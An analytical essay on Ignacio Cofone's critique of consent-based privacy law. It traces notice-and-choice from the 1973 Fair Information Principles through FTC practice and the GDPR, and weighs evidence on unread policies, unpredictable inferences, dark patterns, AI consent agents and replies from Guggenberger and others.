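# Ignacio Cofone's critique of consent and notice-and-choice in privacy law

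## How privacy law came to rest on notice and consent

Privacy law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people, and in much of the world it relies largely on those people's consent. Ignacio Cofone, Professor of Law and Regulation of AI at the University of Oxford, thinks consent cannot protect them. In the *Introduction* to *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023), he argues that people who click "I agree" do not know what they are giving up, and that many companies holding their data never dealt with them. He would model privacy law on tort, the law of harms to others, instead of contract, the law of voluntary agreements, so that companies are responsible for the consequences of what they do with data.

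The people who wrote the founding principles of privacy law gave consent a much smaller part than it has now.

### From five principles to two

In the early 1970s the US government appointed a committee of academics, officials, executives and private citizens to study how computers were changing record-keeping. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1973), set out the five principles that lawyers now call the Fair Information Principles, or FIPs. Under these principles, no system of personal records may be secret. People must have a way to find out what is in their record and how the organisation uses it, a way to correct it, and a way to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Whoever keeps the records must make sure they are reliable and guard against misuse.

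Consent appears once in that list, as a check on new uses. In *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* (2023), the first chapter of his book, Cofone describes the principles as guidelines for the private sector, but the committee had wanted a federal code covering all automated systems of personal data, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations. Congress enacted part of this idea in the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but not companies.

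The principles spread anyway. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted guidelines with eight principles, which it kept when it revised the guidelines in 2013. Under these principles, there should be limits on collecting personal data, and organisations should obtain it fairly and "where appropriate, with the knowledge or consent" of the person (OECD, 2013). Organisations should also state their purposes in advance and keep to them, unless the person consents to another use or the law authorises it. Their duties to keep data accurate and secure apply regardless of consent. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, reports that most of the dozens of privacy regimes adopted after 1980 claim to reflect these guidelines. The European Union's 1995 directive, the forerunner of its present law, went further in limiting what organisations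 may do with data.

The list then shrank, most of all in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that became the country's main privacy regulator, reviewed the existing codes in 1998 and extracted five core principles: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. The agency called notice "the most fundamental" in *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998). Two years later it dropped enforcement from the list. Cate complains that nearly everything left was procedure. The OECD's limits on collection and the rule against incompatible uses had disappeared, so a company could gather whatever data it wanted as long as it gave an accurate notice.

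These two principles prevailed over the others partly because companies acted before regulators did. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, describe how websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, partly to reassure customers and partly to stave off regulation. The Clinton administration largely favoured leaving the matter to industry. In 1998 only 14 percent of the commercial websites in an FTC sample disclosed anything about their information practices; by 2000 the figure was 88 percent.

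The FTC's legal powers also led it toward notice and consent. Congress had given it authority over "unfair and deceptive" trade practices but, outside a few sectors, no privacy statute to enforce. Published privacy policies gave the agency something to enforce, because a company that broke its own promise had deceived its customers. Cofone adds that checking whether a company describes its practices truthfully takes a regulator far fewer resources than deciding which practices are acceptable, and that the technology industry lobbies for notice and consent.

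The agency came to doubt that self-regulation was enough, and in May 2000 it asked Congress for a law on online privacy. Commissioner Thomas Leary objected in a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that clear and conspicuous notice alone should be enough in most cases. Congress had often followed the same model in earlier laws. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as Congress passed it in 1999, required banks to send customers a privacy notice every year, even if nothing in it had changed, and to let them opt out of some transfers of their data to outside marketers. According to Cate, that opt-out was the only choice customers had under the act, apart from changing banks.

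The case for notice and consent was reasonable, because people differ in how much they mind others knowing about them, and a regulator who decides for everybody will get it wrong for many. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, calls the resulting system "privacy self-management", in which each person decides whom to give data to and on what terms. Cate gives the American credit report, which lenders and others update four times a day on average, as an example of where this works poorly. Hardly anyone wants to approve each update, and a report from which borrowers could remove the bad entries would be useless to lenders.

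### A user in America and a user in Europe

Under notice-and-choice, the mainly American model, a company publishes its practices and treats people as having consented if they keep using the service or do not opt out. For example, AOL.com's privacy policy in 1999 said that AOL used its visitor statistics only in aggregate and did not pass names, addresses or telephone numbers to outside companies. Visitors did not have to open the policy or sign it. The FTC could have sued AOL for deception if it had sold their addresses anyway, but if the policy had disclosed the sales, there would have been no broken promise to pursue.

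The FTC could still have tried to call the sale unfair, and Solove and Hartzog think critics underrate this side of its work. They say the agency has used its unfairness power against companies that changed their terms retroactively, collected data by deceit, chose bad default settings or neglected security, and that its settlements have built up into something like a body of common law. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) describes an FTC action against Cartmanager, which supplied online shopping carts and had quietly rented out shoppers' details. Cartmanager had no privacy policy to violate, but its clients had promised in theirs not to sell the data, so even this case depended partly on a company's promise. Cofone's description of the FTC as mostly enforcing what companies say about themselves seems fair, though it would be wrong to say the agency does only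 that.

The European model is stricter about what counts as agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires express consent, meaning a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous act. Continuing to browse does not qualify, and neither does a box the company has ticked in advance.

But consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data under the GDPR. The Irish regulator sets them out in the Data Protection Commission's *Lawful processing*:

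- the person's consent
- the performance of a contract
- compliance with a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests or rights override them

When someone in Dublin orders shoes online, the shop can use her address because it has a contract to deliver them, and it can keep the invoice because tax law requires it to. It may be able to screen the payment for fraud as a legitimate interest. Most uses of her data in this purchase don't require her consent, but the shop has to ask for it to track her across other websites for advertising.

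The claim that privacy law rests on consent is therefore strictly true in some places and only loosely true in others. It fits the United States well, and also Canada, where the government proposed in 2021 to strengthen consumers' control by requiring "meaningful consent". It fits the EU less well, as Cofone recognizes. Kaminski (2024), in *Data Protection*, a largely admiring response to his book, credits him with noticing the six grounds, which she says many people miss. He argues that control, as distinct from consent, remains central to the GDPR through rights such as access and correction, and that control has many of the same defects. This claim is broader than the one about consent and needs its own support.

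Consent may soon matter less in Europe. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for changes to the GDPR and the rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow developers to process personal data without consent when building and running AI systems, on the ground of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on that ground for training, though lawyers have disputed whether the law allows it. The changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the text can change in the negotiations after that.

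### Notice or contract

Lawyers have never agreed on whether a privacy policy is a notice or a contract. Cofone uses signs to explain the difference. A restaurant that posts "no shirt, no service" is telling people about its existing right to turn customers away. A homeowner can warn walkers that they are about to trespass, but a sign saying that trespassers will be shot does not give him the right to shoot them. A notice can sometimes shift a risk, as the warning label on a power tool does, but it cannot create a right. That requires a contract, in which the other side gives up something it could have kept.

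If a privacy policy is a notice, the company was already free to use the data and is only telling people about it, whereas if the policy is a contract, the company needed the user's agreement first.

In 1999 the lawyer Scott Killingsworth argued for reading privacy policies as contracts, in which the website offers to treat information in certain ways and the user accepts by using the site. Lawsuits tested this idea after several airlines shared passenger records with the federal government following the attacks of September 11, 2001. Passengers sued Northwest and JetBlue for breaking their own privacy policies, and in 2004 and 2005 they lost every case that Solove and Hartzog describe, mostly because they could not show damages. One court hearing a claim against Northwest also doubted that the policy was a contract, because "broad statements of company policy" do not generally create one,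 and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

Other courts have been more willing to treat privacy policies as contracts. A federal court in California declined in 2011 to dismiss a contract claim against RockYou, a maker of social media applications, and Canadian courts routinely treat privacy policies as consumer contracts. Companies' own practices have not settled the question. Privacy policies began as pages separate from the terms of use, and while some firms have since folded the policy into those terms, others insist that it is not a contract. Facebook's terms require any dispute to go to the courts of California, a requirement only a contract can impose.

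Much of the disagreement probably depends on what the company was allowed to do before it published a privacy policy. Where no statute restricts the company, the user has little permission to give, so it is natural to read the policy as a notice. Under the GDPR, a company may not process personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds, and giving notice is not one of them. Cofone thinks the contract reading is closer to how the law now works, but he does not think it justifies relying on consent, because in his view the parties to a privacy policy never reach the basic understanding that a contract requires.

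American users could rarely enforce the promises themselves, so the FTC did. It held companies to documents that their customers had apparently not read.

### Who reads the policies

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known estimate of how long an American internet user would need to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular sites typically ran to about 2,500 words, which would take ten minutes to read at an assumed speed of 250 words a minute. For an estimated 1,462 sites a year, that comes to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, within a range of 181 to 304 hours. Valuing leisure time at a fraction of wages and work time at a multiple of wages, they put the national cost at $781 billion a year, when the whole American market for online advertising was worth about $21 billion.

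The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. The audience-measurement firm Nielsen had weekly and monthly counts but no annual one. McDonald and Cranor calculated how much repeat visits reduced the total between a week and a month, then applied the same discount between a month and a year. Over a year, people surely return to old sites more than that, which would make 244 hours too high. McDonald and Cranor thought their method might if anything be conservative, and cited a small study whose 25 participants had visited an average of 390 different sites over a few months. The estimate covers only websites, though Cofone describes it as including apps. It also leaves out the time needed to compare sites' policies, even though the FTC's theory relied on customers choosing sites with better terms so that competition would improve them. Even if the true figure were half as large, nobody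 would spend that much time on privacy policies.

Cofone cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of people read privacy policies, and suspects that the true share is even lower. The New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Have you read your privacy policies* reports that 94 percent of Australians do not read all the policies that apply to them, but this is weaker evidence because many of them may read some. Customers who do not read the terms cannot reward a company for offering better ones, so Cofone concludes that companies will draft terms that serve their own interests.

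Making privacy policies shorter or plainer seems to help readers little. McDonald and Cranor ran an online experiment with 212 participants, 44 of whom they excluded as outliers. They gave each person one of six policies and asked five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. The longest policy had nearly seven times as many words as the shortest, yet the median time to answer the questions ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes. Cofone reports from the empirical literature that simplifying the wording does not improve people's understanding of policies, make them more aware of what companies do with their data, or change their choices.

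Software can read privacy policies for people. Cofone discusses Polisis, which uses AI to turn the policies into diagrams, but he finds that the diagrams don't help people much in working out what happens to their data, and he blames the policies for this. If he is right, reading time is the lesser problem, because someone who spent all 244 hours reading policies would still not know what she had agreed to.

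## Cofone's case that people cannot know what they are agreeing to

Cofone's argument is mainly about what people understand without reading anything. He does not think unread terms are the whole problem with privacy policies, and they can't be, because courts routinely enforce phone contracts that hardly anyone reads.

### No meeting of the minds

Someone who buys a phone plan from AT&T may never see the arbitration clause, but she knows that she will pay money and get phone service. Lawyers call this shared understanding a "meeting of the minds". It is enough to support a standard-form contract, which the company writes and the customer can only accept or refuse, even if some other terms turn out to be invalid. Cofone argues that agreements about data lack this shared understanding because people do not know what they are giving up, much of their data ends up with firms they have never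 heard of, and companies can change their policies unilaterally.

Users of a free social network may know that they are trading their data for the service without knowing how much they are giving up, just as someone can know that a phone plan costs money without knowing the price.

In *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?*, a podcast interview from the Institute for Ethics in AI, Cofone gives the example of a company that writes in its privacy policy that "we share data with third parties". The company may be renting space on another firm's secure server, passing the data to advertisers, or selling it to data brokers, who combine it with other information about the same people and sell the result. These practices carry very different risks, and the user can't tell which one she is accepting. Cofone concludes that she has agreed but not consented, because consent requires some understanding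 of what she is consenting to, including what might go wrong.

The problem in this example is bad drafting. A law could make companies name each recipient and explain what it does with the data, and the GDPR already requires them to disclose at least some of this. A law could also stop companies from changing their terms without asking for consent again. If vague and changing policies were the only problem, better notices would be a reasonable remedy.

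### What companies infer later

A more serious difficulty is that companies often infer the most valuable and risky information from what people disclose. A single "like" on LinkedIn reveals very little, but millions of them, combined with patterns from other people's behaviour, can reveal a lot. In his May 2025 essay *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone mentions personality profiles that Spotify builds from listening habits, and language models that learn to predict political views or mental health traits from the way people write. Users may have agreed to share the underlying data, but he thinks they cannot consent to conclusions they cannot predict.

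An invented example shows how quickly harmless facts add up. Suppose that 5 percent of people have a medical condition they would rather keep private, and a company learns three dull facts about a customer, such as when she shops, what music she plays and which phone she owns. Each fact holds for 40 percent of people with the condition and 10 percent of people without it, so it is four times likelier among those who have it. Within each group the three facts are independent of one another. In a town of 20,000 people, the numbers come out like this:

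| Facts that fit the customer | People with the condition | People without it | Probability that she has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known yet | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| One | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Two | 160 | 190 | 46% |
| Three | 64 | 19 | 77% |

None of the three facts was sensitive, so she would have had no particular reason to withhold them. The inference can also be wrong. Nineteen of the 83 people who fit all three facts do not have the condition, but a company that acts on the inference will treat them as if they did.

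In *Privacy Harms*, Cofone and Robertson (2018) model privacy using this kind of reasoning, which statisticians call Bayesian. An observer who wants to learn some fact about a person starts with a rough belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Each piece of information is a noisy reading centred on the true value. The person's privacy is the standard deviation of the observer's beliefs, or roughly how wide a range of values the observer still finds plausible. She loses privacy as that range narrows. On this view privacy is a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask whether she "gave it up" when she clicked.

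The model works better for quantities, such as income, than for yes-or-no traits. An observer whose estimate rises from 5 to 46 percent becomes less certain by this measure, even though he is now much more likely to treat her as having the condition. The table therefore shows how his beliefs change, but not how Cofone and Robertson would measure the loss.

People sometimes reveal information they did not want to share along with the information they meant to give. Cofone gives the example of April Cox, whom the staffing company Randstad turned away after a drug test revealed that she was taking methadone to recover from a former addiction. In other cases the risk depends on what several companies do. *Beyond Data Ownership*, Cofone's article on proposals to give people property rights in their data, discusses lawsuits against a restaurant that had allegedly printed a card's expiry date on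 a receipt and a pet shop that had printed too many digits of card numbers. Each mistake looks minor, but a thief who hacked several such businesses might be able to combine the details and duplicate the cards, so no single business could have told its customers how large the risk was.

Better notices would help with part of this problem. A company that already plans to estimate its customers' personalities from their playlists can tell them so. But it cannot describe inferences that neither it nor a later buyer of the data has thought of yet, and a clause broad enough to cover them all would be too vague to inform customers. The problem therefore affects any rule that relies on agreement at the time of collection, however well the request is drafted. A law could forbid every use the company had not named in advance, but most of the protection would then come from that restriction rather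 than from the customer's consent.

### Other people's data

Consent rules also assume that a person's data is only about that person. Cofone gives 23andMe as a counterexample. The company analysed customers' DNA to tell them about their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases, but a customer's DNA also contains information about their relatives.

Between April and September 2023, an attacker got into 18,222 accounts at 23andMe by trying passwords stolen from other websites. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), conducted with the UK regulator, the breach affected 6,984,430 customers. The attacker reached most of them through DNA Relatives, an optional feature that let customers share information with their genetic matches. From one account, the attacker could see the names, locations, birth years and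 ethnic origins of thousands of other people.

These seven million people are an imperfect example for Cofone's argument because they had all made some choice. They were customers, and those whom the attacker reached through DNA Relatives had opted in to that feature. They had agreed to share information with relatives, not with the attacker, who got it because other customers had reused passwords and 23andMe had poor security. The breach does show that one person's carelessness can expose another.

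Relatives who never joined 23andMe had not agreed to its terms. Full siblings share about half their DNA on average, so a customer's genetic data allows estimates about a brother who has never heard of the company. The attacker could download raw DNA data from the accounts it entered, and 23andMe confirmed that this data had been compromised for some customers. The regulators' figure of almost seven million does not include relatives who weren't customers. Better notices would not help these relatives, because they were never shown a policy or given a chance to decline. Requiring every relative's permission before anyone could take a DNA test would hardly be workable, and it would let any one of them block the others from testing.

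Cofone extends the point from relatives to people who merely resemble each other. A new TikTok user gets well-chosen videos within minutes because the app compares her first few swipes with the data it has on everybody else. In *Beyond Data Ownership*, he calls each individual "a prisoner of other people's choices".

I think this extension proves less than the DNA case does.

Medical researchers also draw conclusions about all smokers from the smokers who took part in their studies, and few people think the rest should have been able to refuse. Cofone would probably not object to this research, since he does not regard every inference as harmful. He objects that one person's consent does not show whether an inference about someone else is acceptable.

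De-identified data, from which a company has removed names and other identifiers, raises a similar problem. Privacy statutes generally don't cover it, so companies can use it without asking for consent. But a company that knows a customer is gay can use anonymous statistics about the preferences and behaviour of gay people to learn more about him than his own data would reveal. Someone may also re-identify the data long after a consent rule could have applied.

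### Who bears the risk afterwards

Cofone thinks consent would fail even if people knew every risk when they agreed. Once a company has their data, it decides how well to protect it and what to do with it, while other people suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong. A company will take more risks when someone else suffers the consequences, which economists call moral hazard.

He makes this argument in *Beyond Data Ownership* against politicians such as Andrew Yang, who want people to own their data and share in the profits. In practice, Cofone says, such proposals mean that companies may take data only with consent and at an agreed price. That rule no longer constrains the company once the sale is over. The company then has reason to spend less on protection, for example by choosing cheap encryption that is easy to break, and to pursue profitable uses of the data that are dangerous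 for others. Existing privacy statutes have a milder form of the same problem insofar as they rely on consent at the time of collection.

Suppose, using invented figures, that better encryption would cost a company $1 per user and spare each user $5 in expected harm. The encryption is worth buying, but a company that pays for none of the harm saves a dollar by skipping it. A well-informed user might foresee this and demand $5 more for her data. Once the company has paid her, though, it still saves a dollar by skipping the encryption. Cofone favours liability because a company that had to pay for the harm would have a reason to buy the encryption.

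Cofone argues that a contract requiring the encryption would not solve the problem, because the user cannot see what the company does afterwards and so cannot hold it to its promise. That obstacle is a lack of information, so his claim that moral hazard would persist even if people had "perfect information" is too strong, unless he means only what they know when they agree. The problem would shrink if people or regulators could monitor companies and enforce their promises.

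23andMe illustrates both the incentive and its limits. The company told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its UK counterpart that it had not required two-step login because it wanted to avoid friction for users. Fewer than 22 percent of customers had turned on two-step login or a comparable protection. In March 2025, after the breach and mounting losses, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. The company faced consequences too, but its customers were left not knowing which company would acquire their data.

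Cofone's main example, the dating app Grindr, is less convincing. In 2021 Grindr faced a Norwegian fine of a tenth of its global turnover over the information it sent to third parties. Cofone uses the case to show what companies do once users have agreed. But the regulator acted against Grindr under a strict consent rule, objecting that users' agreement was inadequate because they had to accept or reject the whole policy.

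### Why people share anyway

All this assumes that people would mind if they knew. Perhaps they don't care very much, and clicking "I agree" reflects their preferences well enough. In one experiment, nearly 90 percent of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90 percent gave their name and address in exchange for a loyalty card. Researchers call this gap between words and behaviour the privacy paradox.

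In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) argues that there is no paradox when people say they value privacy but give away their data. He thinks they are mostly responding to risks that they cannot calculate. A common alternative explanation is temptation, meaning that people want the service now and give too little weight to later harm.

His reasoning starts from a result in economics. Suppose you can have $100 now or $150 in a year. The person promising the $150 is either completely reliable or has an 80 percent chance of going bankrupt each year, and you think the two are equally likely. The chance that you get paid is 60 percent, so the promise is worth $90 on average and you take the $100. If both payments are due a year later, your choice matters only if the person is still solvent after the first year, and someone who has survived that year is probably the reliable kind.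 The chance of surviving another year is then about 87 percent, which makes the $150 worth $130, so you choose to wait for it. You have switched to the larger payment without any weakness of will.

Privacy decisions involve a small burden now, such as half an hour spent on settings, and an unknown chance of harm later. Cofone argues that full information at the time of the decision would not remove the uncertainty, because the risk depends on what companies do with the data afterwards. Surgery is different because, although the patient doesn't know how her own operation will go, the surgeon can often tell her what share of such operations go wrong.

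It is less clear why an unknown risk should lead people to share more, since a cautious person might share less. Cofone suggests that people downplay harms they find vague, or reason that nothing bad will happen because nothing has happened yet. He may well be right, but this sounds more like a bias than a rational response to uncertainty.

He tested the two explanations in an online experiment with 357 Americans. People who fear temptation should be willing to pay to commit early, whereas people who face uncertainty should be willing to pay to keep their options open. Participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more information about the website, and the vouchers arrived at the same time whenever they decided.

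When waiting was free, 21.8 percent chose to wait. When waiting cost $1, the share fell to 14.4 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. When deciding immediately cost $1, the share who waited rose to 60.8 percent. Only 10 percent paid the dollar to lock in the private option. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty was therefore the main influence on their choices.

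The large jump is weaker evidence than it looks. Waiting paid a dollar more in that group, so people who cared only about money would have waited too. Most people in the comparison group had decided immediately, so there was also far more room for a shift towards waiting than away from it. The more direct comparison is between the 17 people who paid for flexibility and the 12 who paid to commit to privacy, but those numbers are too small to be conclusive. Cofone had also told participants that he would publish nothing sensitive, so that they would not expect real consequences. This helped him isolate how much they valued privacy for its own sake, but it removed most of the uncertainty about future harm that his theory is about. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people want help resisting temptation, but it does not show that incalculable risk explains why they click "I agree".

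His recommendations are also more favourable to notices than his book, in which he had little hope for simpler policies. He wants companies to disclose what kinds of inferences they draw and where data goes next, with standard labels like those on food. The two positions are compatible if the new disclosures concern consequences rather than practices, and if regulators and auditors read the detailed versions. He still thinks regulation can reduce but hardly eliminate the uncertainty, so he supports a right to have data erased, which lets people revise a decision when they learn more. In a response to the book, *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, Zeitouni (2026) similarly wants to keep control as an ideal but treat it as an ongoing process instead of a single act of consent.

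### The consent Cofone still accepts

Cofone still thinks consent matters in privacy. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, a February 2025 reply to commentators on his book, Cofone (2025) explains that he considers only "online agreements-at-scale" unimportant, because they do not amount to consent in any meaningful sense.

In *Beyond Data Ownership*, Cofone cites Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog on what better consent would look like. They think digital consent is valid only when people face such choices rarely, can easily imagine the harm and have reason to take the decision seriously. In *The Consent Illusion*, a chapter of the book, Cofone (2023) also treats refusals as a valid form of consent. This seems right, since a person can say no without knowing everything a company might do with her data.

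The clarification covers only part of his case. Vague policies and unpredictable inferences are reasons to doubt that a click is consent at all, but relational data and moral hazard are problems even when the consent is real. A woman might join a genetic study understanding exactly what the researchers plan to do. Her data also reveals information about her brother, who has not agreed to anything, and she has no way to check how well the hospital looks after it.

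## Whether stricter consent rules would work

Cofone thinks stricter consent rules would fail too, partly because companies manipulate people's choices. The usual proposals would require companies to ask before they collect data and to explain the risks properly.

### Who designs the screen

The company that wants a website visitor's data also designs the screen that asks for consent. It can show different versions to different visitors and keep whichever gets the most agreement, so it soon knows more about its users' biases than regulators do. If a regulator bans one trick, the company can look for another. An opt-in rule gives it more reason to do so, because doing nothing no longer counts as consent.

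For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected consent pop-ups from 680 popular British websites and judged that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements of European law. They then tested the eight most common designs on a small sample of 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

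Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran a bigger experiment for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered nearly 2,000 Americans an identity-theft protection plan that nobody had asked for. When people were given a plain choice to accept or decline, 11.3 percent accepted. A mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and added steps to declining, raised this to 25.8 percent. An aggressive version, which also made people go through several screens of information before they could refuse, raised it to 41.9 percent. Only the aggressive version made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation still has a reason to use mild manipulation. The participants were deciding whether to take a service, not whether to share data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to cookie banners.

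More recent work suggests that manipulation only partly explains why people accept cookies. In *Designing consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) varied the cookie banners people saw as they browsed. Hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected their choices, but even without such tricks people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Some presumably didn't mind, and others wanted to get to the page.

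Many of the worst designs are already illegal. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, cites a finding that fewer than 15 percent of the 10,000 most popular European websites have banners that fully comply with the GDPR. Bruegel blames this partly on underfunded regulators but mostly on the profit companies make when people click "accept". The think tank suggests letting users choose a consent service and making companies bargain with that service for access, so that the service earns money by pleasing users.

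Manipulation seems easier to fix than the problem of unpredictable inferences, because a law could prescribe one standard consent banner or stop companies from asking for consent on their own screens.

### Software that answers for people

One way to do this is to have people set their preferences once, in a browser or another program, which then answers every website for them. Such tools exist, including the browser plug-in Consent-O-Matic, but few people use them. An AI assistant could go further by reading every policy, comparing it with what its user has said she cares about, and refusing consent on her behalf. This would spare her nearly all of the 244 hours of reading that McDonald and Cranor estimated.

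The German advertising industry objected to such "consent agents" in an open letter this spring, and six researchers from Germany and Austria replied with their own. According to ECDF's *Researchers counter advertising industry* (2026), the researchers consider these agents currently the only way for consumers to make informed decisions. But the agents face practical obstacles. Many browser makers profit from personal data themselves, as Bruegel points out, and could make the settings confusing. An article in Tech Policy Press explains that an agent's "I agree" binds the user only if the agent acted under an authority that holds against third parties. The agent also needs a lot of information about its user, and *From Chat to Agent* (2026) argues that people already misunderstand how AI systems handle the information they share.

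Even a perfect assistant could not warn its user about a use of her data that nobody has decided on yet. Suppose the assistant lets a supermarket record her purchases, and three years later an insurer finds that certain purchases predict illness. The assistant could not have warned her, because the supermarket did not know about the link either.

It could still help her at that point. AEI, a free-market American think tank, also assumes that companies can't ask in advance about uses they haven't thought of, but it objects that the GDPR therefore blocks valuable ones. Asking people again is expensive, and the company may have lost touch with them. If everyone had an assistant, asking again would cost little, so the law could reasonably require fresh consent for every new purpose. That would be better than one click at the start, but it wouldn't help someone whom the insurer assesses using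 other people's purchases, because nobody would need to ask her anything.

### Permission instead of contract

Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks Cofone gives up on consent too early. In *Privacy Beyond Consent*, his reply to Cofone's book, Guggenberger (2024) uses a distinction from Margaret Jane Radin's work on standard-form contracts. In World A, equals negotiate a contract and know what they are signing, while in World B, companies impose dense terms that nobody reads. Guggenberger agrees with Cofone that privacy policies belong to World B, but he does not think this discredits consent in general.

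Guggenberger first objects that Cofone treats consent to data use as a kind of contract. People who sign a contract remain bound by it, whereas the GDPR lets them freely withdraw consent at any time. He therefore compares it to consent in medicine or sex, which justifies an act only at the moment it is given. Some American laws are similar. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets patients revoke most authorisations to use their data and restricts how far providers can require them as a condition of service.

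Guggenberger is right about the GDPR, but the point may support Cofone's critique as much as it weakens it. Courts enforce phone contracts that customers have not read, but a patient who signs a surgeon's form without reading it has not given informed consent. If consent to data use is a permission, like consent to surgery, it arguably requires more understanding than a contract does, so clicking "accept" falls even further short of what is required.

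The right to withdraw consent is also less useful for data than for surgery. A patient can withdraw before the operation, but a user's withdrawal stops only further processing, and by then the company may have sold the data or trained a model on it. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mismatch between the right to erasure and trained models, because the right presupposes that a company can find the data and undo what it did with it, while what a model learns from the data is spread throughout its parameters.

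### Consent that does not scale

Guggenberger argues mainly that consent fails today because the law requires so little of it. Before surgery, an anaesthetist explains the possible side effects to each patient. The law could likewise require a platform's staff to explain the risks of personalised advertising in person to every user before showing her an ad. He admits this sounds absurd but thinks it shows that meaningful consent is possible and that the present business model could not continue under it. He calls such a requirement more radical than any liability regime. It would limit data use because companies could not get such consent from millions of people.

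A hypothetical platform with 200 million users would spend €1.5 billion, or €7.50 per user, to give each of them a 15-minute conversation with staff who cost €30 an hour. A very profitable platform could afford to do that once, but users could not keep up. Someone who visited 1,462 websites a year, as in McDonald and Cranor's estimate, would spend 365 hours in these conversations, or an hour every day. Strict consent might therefore spare the largest platforms, which people use daily, and shut out small websites that they visit once.

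Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, are more hopeful that strict consent could work as consent. They agree that today's consent is an illusion, but they propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", which would require a company to produce reliable evidence that a person understands the consequential terms. The company could use the kind of questions employers already include in online ethics training. They report that their preliminary experiments show this is feasible, and that it would not be too expensive.

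The case for consent is probably strongest if companies must test whether people understand the terms, because a company would then be worse off for any confusion it caused. If it used a dark pattern to hurry people past the terms, it would have no evidence that they understood them. But answering the questions would take time. McDonald and Cranor's participants needed around 20 minutes to answer five questions about a single policy. Such tests therefore suit rare and serious decisions, such as giving a company one's DNA, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer themselves identify five contexts where they think the case is strong. A test can also cover only what the company knows when it writes the questions.

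### Biometric law in Illinois and Texas

Guggenberger cites Illinois and Texas as evidence that strict consent rules limit data use. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to notify people in writing and get a written release before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they do not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself. Texas passed a similar consent rule in 2009, but only its attorney general can sue.

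Guggenberger's description of companies pulling applications and paying billions is accurate, although the payments he calls fines were mostly settlements. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over software that recognised faces in photographs and suggested names for them. Its parent company, Meta, paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google paid the state $1.375 billion in 2025 in a settlement that also covered location tracking. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched their selfies with paintings, and in 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

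It is less clear that the consent requirement itself was responsible. Texas had the same requirement on paper for more than a decade before its attorney general first sued under it, in 2022, and it evidently did little until then. In Illinois, anyone affected could sue. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that every scan counts as a separate violation, which the defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated could have cost it more than $17 billion. The Illinois legislature then reduced companies' potential liability. An amendment of August 2024 limits each person to one recovery from a company for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. It also allows electronic signatures.

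Consent also limited some uses much more than others. Many of the Illinois lawsuits concerned employers whose workers clocked in with a fingerprint. An employer can comply by giving each worker a form, and a worker who needs the job will probably sign it. Facebook had a harder problem because it could ask its own users but not the strangers in their photographs. Strict consent limits data use mainly where a company cannot reach the people concerned, and it may only add paperwork where the company can reach them and has power over them.

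### Meta in Europe

Guggenberger's other example is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining its users' data from other websites and apps without their consent. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The court was sceptical, and held that Meta's legitimate interests could not justify personalised advertising without consent. It added that users must be able to refuse without giving up the service. Guggenberger thought it plausible that the ruling would end personalised advertising in Europe "as we know it".

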